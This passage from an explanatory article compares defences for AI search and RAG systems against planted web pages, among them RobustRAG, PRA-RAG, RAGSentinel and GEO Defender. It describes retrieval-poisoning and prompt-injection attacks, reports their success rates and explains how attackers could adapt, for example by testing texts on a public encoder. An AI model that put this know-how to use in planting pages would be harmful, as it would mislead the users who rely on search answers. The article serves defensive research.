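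How credible the cited sites appear depends heavily on the ratings used. Xu and colleagues scored sites numerically and found that those cited in AI Overviews rated higher than those in conventional search. An earlier study by Aral and colleagues sorted sites into credibility categories and found the opposite. Different queries may explain part of the difference, but a filter based on one scale could still exclude sites that the other would keep.

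A rating for a whole site can also miss a problem with a single page. In a test, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and the answer quoted one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as if it were news. A high rating for Radio France would have made this mistake more likely. New sites have no record to rate. If a system treats them as neutral, an attacker can keep escaping bad ratings by registering new domains. Treating them as unreliable would penalise honest new sites.

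Labels for single-source claims avoid some of these difficulties because nobody has to rate the publisher. The system counts the retrieved sources that support each statement and labels any statement that has only one. In the AI Overview about hula-hooping traffic officers, an accurate note that only one website had reported the story would have made it much less convincing.

DeepTRACE already collects the information needed to find statements that depend on a single source, but one of its measures rewards that dependence. It scores a system higher when more of its listed sources are "necessary", meaning that each is the only support for at least one statement. A planted page with a claim found nowhere else counts as necessary, so it can raise this score.

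Such labels could become so common that readers ignore them. GPT-5 Deep Research averaged 1.4 citations per statement, of which 79.1% were accurate, and these made up 87.5% of all the accurate citations it could have given. If its listed sources supported 87.5% of all statements, each supported statement had on average

1.4 × 0.791 / 0.875 / 0.875 ≈ 1.4 sources

By this rough estimate, more than half the supported statements had only one source. It would make more sense to reserve the label for claims where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as medical advice, accusations and telephone numbers. The label would also not flag claims whose sources had been fabricated to agree.

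### Do these signals favour established publishers?

Large publishers can more easily obtain ratings, manage signing keys and get other sites to repeat their reports. A patient who describes a side effect before any journal does, or a small site that breaks a story, lacks these advantages but may still be right. Those who promote provenance signals may also benefit from them. The EBU study, in which the broadcasters' own journalists graded the answers, calls for AI companies to link prominently to original content and for regulators to consider the prominence of public broadcasters' material.

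A system can show where a claim came from without ranking the source lower or excluding it. For example, an answer could include a patient's forum post and identify it as one person's experience, which tells the reader more than leaving it out or presenting it as established fact. Raters can also judge whether a publisher corrects its errors and names its authors, which a small site can do as well as a large one. A system can also require more evidence for claims about medicines than for claims about restaurants, so that newcomers face the strictest checks only where a false claim could do serious harm.

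Labelling sources only partly answers the objection, because readers may trust a labelled forum comment less even when it is correct. This loss of trust seems acceptable for a support number, where the company's own site is usually the right authority. It is harder to justify for product reviews, since the established source may be the manufacturer and the best evidence against its claims may come from unknown customers.

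## RobustRAG: answering from each source separately

RobustRAG limits how much any single source can affect the answer, without relying on someone's judgement of the publishers as ratings and labels do. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had the LLM answer the question from each retrieved text separately and then combined the answers. They present this as the first defence against planted texts with a formal guarantee. For certain questions, they could prove that the answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes, as long as the attacker controls no more than a stated number of the retrieved texts.

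In an ordinary RAG system, one planted text can discredit all the others, as in the CorruptRAG attack. RobustRAG has the model answer from each text separately, so a planted text cannot influence the answers drawn from clean texts. It produces only one answer out of ten, however persuasive it is.

The proof holds even against an attacker who knows the question, the model, the collection and the defence, and who can place the planted texts at any rank. It therefore covers false claims, hidden instructions and attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas an experiment can only show that particular attacks failed.

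### Why a vote resists a few planted texts

The proof is simplest for a multiple-choice question. The model processes each of the *k* retrieved texts separately and either votes for an answer or abstains. Suppose the attacker adds *m* texts, which push the *m* lowest-ranked clean texts out of the top *k*. Among the clean texts that remain, *c* produce votes for the correct answer and *w* produce votes for the most common wrong one.

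The attacker can't reduce *c*, because the planted texts have no effect on how the model reads the clean ones. The most damaging use of the *m* planted votes is to give them all to the leading wrong answer, which then has *w* + *m*. The correct answer is certain to win if

*c* > *w* + *m*, or equivalently *c* − *w* > *m*

Suppose an attacker controls two of ten texts (*m* = 2). If six of the eight clean texts yield the correct answer, one yields a wrong answer and one yields none, the correct answer wins by 6 votes to at most 3. With *m* = 3, if three of the seven clean texts yield the correct answer, one yields a wrong answer and three yield none, the attacker can win by 4 votes to 3.

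Even if every clean text votes correctly, the condition becomes 10 − *m* > *m*, which holds only if at most four of the ten texts are planted.

An attacker who edits existing texts, for example on Wikipedia, does more damage per text because each edit can remove a correct vote and add a wrong one. The correct answer's lead among the original ten therefore has to exceed 2*m*. A six-to-one lead would survive two edits (4 to 3) but not three (3 to 4).

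### Combining answers by their keywords

A vote works only when the answers match exactly. To a simple counting program, "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are two different answers. Xiang and colleagues therefore designed a version that counts keywords:

1. The system divides the retrieved texts into groups of neighbouring results. By default, each group contains one text.
2. The LLM answers the question from each group alone, or says that it doesn't know.
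3. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within one answer doesn't increase its count.
4. The program discards keywords that appear in fewer than μ answers.
5. The LLM receives the question and the remaining keywords, without any of the retrieved texts, and writes the final answer.

The threshold is

μ = min(α*n*, β)

where *n* is the number of groups that produced an answer. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. If eight of ten texts produce an answer, μ is 1.6, so a keyword must appear in at least two answers. A false support number from one planted page appears in only one, and the program discards it.

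If only five texts produce an answer, μ falls to 1 and the false number reaches the final step. The threshold has to fall because a question with few useful sources might otherwise lose all its keywords. But this makes the filter weakest when a planted page has the fewest useful sources to compete with.

To prove that an answer is safe, the researchers sort the keywords from the clean texts by their counts. Some will always pass the threshold, and others can't reach it even with *m* extra mentions. The attacker can control whether the rest pass, so the researchers run the LLM on every possible combination of them and check that it always answers correctly. Ten such keywords require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If there are more than 15, they count the question as unprotected. The proof also needs a threshold above *m*, since otherwise the attacker could get any invented word past it and the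 list of possible inputs would be endless.

Only researchers can run this check, because it requires a clean set of texts and the correct answer, and the operator of a live system has neither.

### Combining answers token by token

Keywords lose too much information for a long answer such as a biography, so RobustRAG's other version combines the sources while the model is writing. At each step, the LLM calculates the probability of every possible next token separately for each group of texts, and the system adds up these probabilities across the groups. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a threshold η, the system writes the token with the highest total. Otherwise it writes the token that the model would choose without any retrieved texts.

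A probability can't exceed 1, so each planted text can add at most 1 to a token's total. With *m* planted texts, the leading token is certain to win if its lead among the clean texts is greater than η + *m*. Suppose nine clean texts about who runs OpenAI give "Sam" a total of 5.2 and "Tim" 0.6. One planted text could reduce the lead from 4.6 to no less than 3.6, so "Sam" would still win when η is 0.

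When the lead is smaller, the attacker may be able to make the system switch to the token chosen without retrieval. The proof then covers both continuations and takes the worst finished answer as the guaranteed result. The proof fails if the attacker could force any other token.

Raising η makes the model rely more on what it learned in training, which planted pages can't change while it is answering. For biographies written by Llama 2 7B, raising η from 1 to 4 increased the guaranteed quality score from about 39 to 42 out of 100, but lowered the score without an attack from 71 to 62. This version also needs access to the model's token probabilities, while the keyword version works with any LLM that returns text.

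### Certified and measured accuracy

Xiang and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on sets of 100 questions, using ten texts per question. Their "certified accuracy" is the share of questions with a provably correct answer. The table shows results for Llama 2 with one planted text, and the attack is the one from PoisonedRAG. RealtimeQA consists of questions about recent news.

| Questions and method | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified | Ordinary RAG, attacked | RobustRAG, attacked |
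|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA multiple choice, vote | 79% | 78% | 69% | – | – |
| RealtimeQA short answers, keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% | 9% | 64% |
| RealtimeQA short answers, tokens | 61% | 61% | 31% | 9% | 60% |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 57% | 56% | 31% | 33% | 55% |
| Natural Questions, tokens | 57% | 53% | 36% | 33% | 51% |

On RealtimeQA's short answers, the keyword version cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 76% to 11%, and the token version cut it to 3%. They cut the success rate of prompt injection attacks from 97% to 12% and 5%, respectively.

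The keyword version answered 64% of these questions correctly under PoisonedRAG's attack, but only 34% were provably safe. The best possible attack would leave its accuracy somewhere between these figures. The other 66% include the 36% that RobustRAG got wrong without an attack, so they don't measure how many answers an attacker could change. With only 100 questions tested, the provably safe share of similar questions could plausibly be from about 25% to 43%.

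RobustRAG reduced accuracy only slightly on most of these questions. The largest loss was seven percentage points, for Mistral with the token version on RealtimeQA. Putting three texts in each group removed this loss but weakened the guarantee, since ten texts then form only four groups and one planted text controls a quarter of the answers. Retrieving more texts improved both accuracy and the guarantee, but the gains shrank beyond ten texts because lower-ranked texts added little useful information.

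### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee fails when the attacker controls more texts than the operator assumed. With five planted texts out of ten, certified accuracy fell to zero. Xiang and colleagues focused on one planted text because they thought a trusted search engine was unlikely to return many. But one person can run several sites that agree with one another, as in SearchGEO's tests, and each planted text counts separately towards *m*. An operator could allow each site only one vote, which would stop an attacker from using many pages on the same site, but the attacker could still register several domains.

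Equal voting also gives every publisher the same weight, so three new sites can outvote two official ones. Tran and colleagues describe a later system, ReliabilityRAG, that searches for a consistent majority among the retrieved texts and also factors in how reliable their sources are. This requires rating publishers, a difficulty RobustRAG avoided.

RobustRAG also can't help when no clean source contains the correct answer. If it had retrieved Thomas Germain's hot-dog article and nine irrelevant pages, nine answers would have been "I don't know" and the only keywords would have come from the hoax. Xiang and colleagues don't try to protect such questions, arguing that even a person couldn't answer accurately from the retrieved texts unless the useful ones outnumbered the malicious ones. A vote can also reject a true report. For example, the first page to report a lamp's recall could lose to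 nine older reviews that call the lamp safe.

Some questions can only be answered by combining texts. A shopper might ask which of two star lamp projectors has the longer guarantee, when each manufacturer's page covers only its own lamp. A model that reads the pages separately can't compare the guarantees. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested RobustRAG on such questions from HotpotQA with Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Without an attack, RobustRAG's accuracy was 16 to 21 percentage points lower than that of ordinary RAG. Three kinds of attack succeeded 19–40% of the time on these questions, compared with 3–18% on the other two question sets.

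Xiang and colleagues suggest dividing such questions into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each. An error in any of the simpler answers could still make the final answer wrong. If RobustRAG certified 34% of the simpler questions, and an original question divided into two independent ones, it would certify both about 12% of the time (0.34²).

### PRA-RAG: a guarantee about meaning

RobustRAG has to run the LLM many times for each question. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this work by combining the texts before the LLM answers. Their system retrieves eight texts and forms all 56 possible sets of three. It represents each set as a vector and chooses the set whose vector is closest to more than half of the others. It then averages the vectors of the three chosen texts, giving more weight to those most similar to the question, and passes the result to the LLM.

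The method depends on most sets being free of planted texts. For *k* retrieved texts and sets of *s* texts, the condition is

C(*k* − *m*, *s*) > ½ × C(*k*, *s*)

where C(*k*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* texts from *k*. One planted text leaves C(7, 3) = 35 clean sets out of 56, which is a majority. Two leave only 20. With these settings, PRA-RAG can therefore tolerate one planted text out of eight, while a vote could in principle tolerate three. Tan and colleagues give the share of poisoned texts in their main tests as 20%, or 1.6 out of eight. If they rounded this up to two, the tests went beyond the guarantee.

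PRA-RAG's guarantee also differs in that it limits how far planted texts can change the direction of the combined vector, but does not ensure a correct answer. With Mistral 7B under PoisonedRAG's attack on Natural Questions, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Vectors that far apart have a cosine similarity of 0.33, so the guarantee allows the content to change considerably.

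PRA-RAG performed better in tests than this loose limit might suggest. With GPT-5 mini, the newest model that Tan and colleagues tested, four kinds of attack succeeded in at most 9% of cases across three question sets. On HotpotQA with Mistral, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 3% of the time against PRA-RAG and 24% of the time against RobustRAG. But PRA-RAG answered only 37% of those attacked questions correctly, while RobustRAG answered 56%. Many of PRA-RAG's answers were wrong but weren't the ones the attacker had chosen.

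The loss of accuracy without an attack depends on the model. With Vicuna 7B on Natural Questions, accuracy fell from 67% to 53%, although Tan and colleagues state that it remained largely unaffected overall.

### RAGSentinel: removing the text that stands apart

Quan and colleagues' own defence, RAGSentinel, removes suspicious texts and lets the LLM read the rest together. It can therefore do better than a system that keeps every text separate on questions that require combining facts from several texts.

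RAGSentinel runs a separate model, the encoder, on the question alone and then on the question with each retrieved text, and records how much each text changes the encoder's internal values. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and looks for texts that differ from the rest. It uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others, as the centre of the group. A few extreme values shift this point much less than an average. On a single line, for example, the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have an average of 22 but a median of 3.

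RAGSentinel scores each text by its distance from the centre and from its nearest neighbours. It discards texts that are too far away and passes at most half of the originals to the LLM.

Quan and colleagues prove that the selected texts include no planted ones if planted texts make up less than half of those retrieved and the encoder separates them clearly enough from the clean texts. An operator can't check this separation for a live question without already knowing which texts are planted. Even when both conditions hold, the selected texts may still contain mistakes.

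RAGSentinel detects texts that differ from the majority, although it assumes that a false claim itself leaves a trace in the encoder's internal numbers. It might therefore remove a correct text that contradicts several outdated ones.

When one of the ten texts was planted, attacks succeeded in at most 11% of cases across the three models and question sets. With two planted texts, PoisonedRAG's success rate against Mistral stayed below 14%. With four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

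### The cost of robust aggregation

RobustRAG called the LLM ten times in Xiang and colleagues' tests with Mistral, but took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG because each call read only one text. RAGSentinel needs 11 runs of the encoder for ten texts but calls the LLM only once, and Quan and colleagues found it about three times faster than RobustRAG. In Tan and colleagues' tests, PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question and RobustRAG 26 to 27 seconds. However, PRA-RAG's computation grows quickly with more texts. There are 1,140 ways to choose three texts from 20 and 15,504 ways to choose five, so a larger system would have to use a random sample of these sets.

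The loss of accuracy may matter more than the delay, because it affects every question, including those that nobody has attacked. If a defence lowers accuracy on clean questions by *L* and raises it on attacked ones by *G*, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of questions under attack is greater than

*L* / (*L* + *G*)

The last column of the table applies this formula to Quan and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B, with one text planted by PoisonedRAG's method.

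| Questions | Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Attack success | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 78% | 56% | 38% | – |
| | RobustRAG | 67% | 68% | 6% | 48% |
| | RAGSentinel | 71% | 68% | 3% | 37% |
| HotpotQA | None | 76% | 43% | 51% | – |
| | RobustRAG | 55% | 64% | 23% | 50% |
| | RAGSentinel | 61% | 60% | 6% | 47% |
| MS-MARCO | None | 86% | 60% | 32% | – |
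| | RobustRAG | 79% | 80% | 6% | 26% |
| | RAGSentinel | 72% | 71% | 5% | 56% |

By this measure, attackers would have to target at least a quarter of all questions before either defence was worth using. The shares are rough because the measurements are probably quite noisy. RobustRAG's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 55% to 64% under attack, and a planted falsehood shouldn't improve the answers. With Mistral on MS-MARCO, RobustRAG was more accurate than ordinary RAG even without an attack.

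Overall accuracy also gives every wrong answer the same weight, although someone who is told that the system can't find a support number is much better off than someone who calls a scammer. An operator could therefore reserve these defences for questions where a false answer would do serious harm.

### GEO Defender: demoting rewritten pages

RobustRAG, PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel all rely on planted texts disagreeing with the clean ones, so they have little to detect when a seller rewrites an accurate page to make AI search engines more likely to cite it. Li and colleagues designed GEO Defender for this case. It first reorders the candidate pages, then guides how the model uses those that remain.

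Li and colleagues built the first part by training a small addition to an existing ranking model. The training examples taught it to rank an original page, and another honest page on the same question, above the rewritten version. Training also discouraged it from changing the order of the two honest pages. The ranking model then passes the top five of ten candidates to the LLM.

The other part is a set of written guidelines that goes into the LLM's prompt. To write them, an LLM compared answers that avoided the rewritten page with answers that used it or ignored too many honest pages. It turned the differences into advice on signs of manipulation and on cases where a similar-looking page is probably honest. The answering model doesn't change, so the method also works with commercial models.

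Li and colleagues built both parts using only 36 examples from three rewriting methods. They tested the defence on 616 cases from seven methods, four of which were not used to build it. Averaged across five models, attack success (the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source) fell from about half to 6.20%. With Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 52.92% to 5.52%. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5. Its last column compares the use of honest pages with their use when no rewritten page was among the candidates.

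| Defence | Attack success | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.45% | 89.66% |
| Perplexity filter | 43.67% | 87.44% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 36.36% | 71.67% |
| New ranking only | 10.06% | 98.79% |
| Guidelines only | 10.39% | 77.99% |
| Full GEO Defender | 5.03% | 86.68% |

The fixed warning helped somewhat, but mainly by making GPT-5.5 less likely to use any source. The new ranking did much better and hardly reduced the use of honest pages. Adding the guidelines halved the remaining attacks but also made the model use fewer honest pages. An automated judge found almost no change in answer quality.

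Guidelines written for one model also worked on the others, with success rates of 4.06% to 9.09%. An operator might therefore be able to keep them after switching models.

GEO Defender can't detect why someone rewrote a page. Li and colleagues accept that optimization and manipulation differ in intent, not mechanism. An honest clinic that used the same methods to make its advice easier to find could therefore lose its place too. If a typical answer used three of the ten candidates, an average page would appear in 30% of answers. A rate of 6.20% would then mean the defence had pushed the rewritten page far below an ordinary one.

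### Attackers who adapt, and the live web

RobustRAG's guarantee covers attackers who know exactly how it works, provided they stay within the assumed number of texts. The newer defences rely more on experiments. Tan and colleagues tested PRA-RAG against four existing attacks. Li and colleagues tested GEO Defender against seven rewriting methods designed to win citations, not to get past it.

Quan and colleagues tested RAGSentinel against attackers who knew its method. The attackers wrote several versions of a planted text and chose the one most likely to get past a particular part of the filter. On HotpotQA, this raised the attack success rate from 8% to at most 11%. But the attackers had no access to the encoder. RAGSentinel's default encoder is a public model, so someone who guessed which encoder an operator used could download it and test planted texts on it privately. Quan and colleagues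 acknowledge that defending against an attacker with direct access to the encoder remains an open problem.

GEO Defender's results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are the only ones here from leading commercial models of 2026. Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on much older models, and Quan and colleagues later tested it on models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models might read each text more accurately, but the correct answer wouldn't get more votes if the texts didn't contain it.

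None of the main experiments placed pages on the live web. Xiang and colleagues used texts that Google Search had returned, but inserted the planted ones themselves. The other teams used public question sets or prepared lists of pages. The experiments therefore don't show how many planted texts a real search engine would return, which an operator needs to know to choose a realistic *m*.
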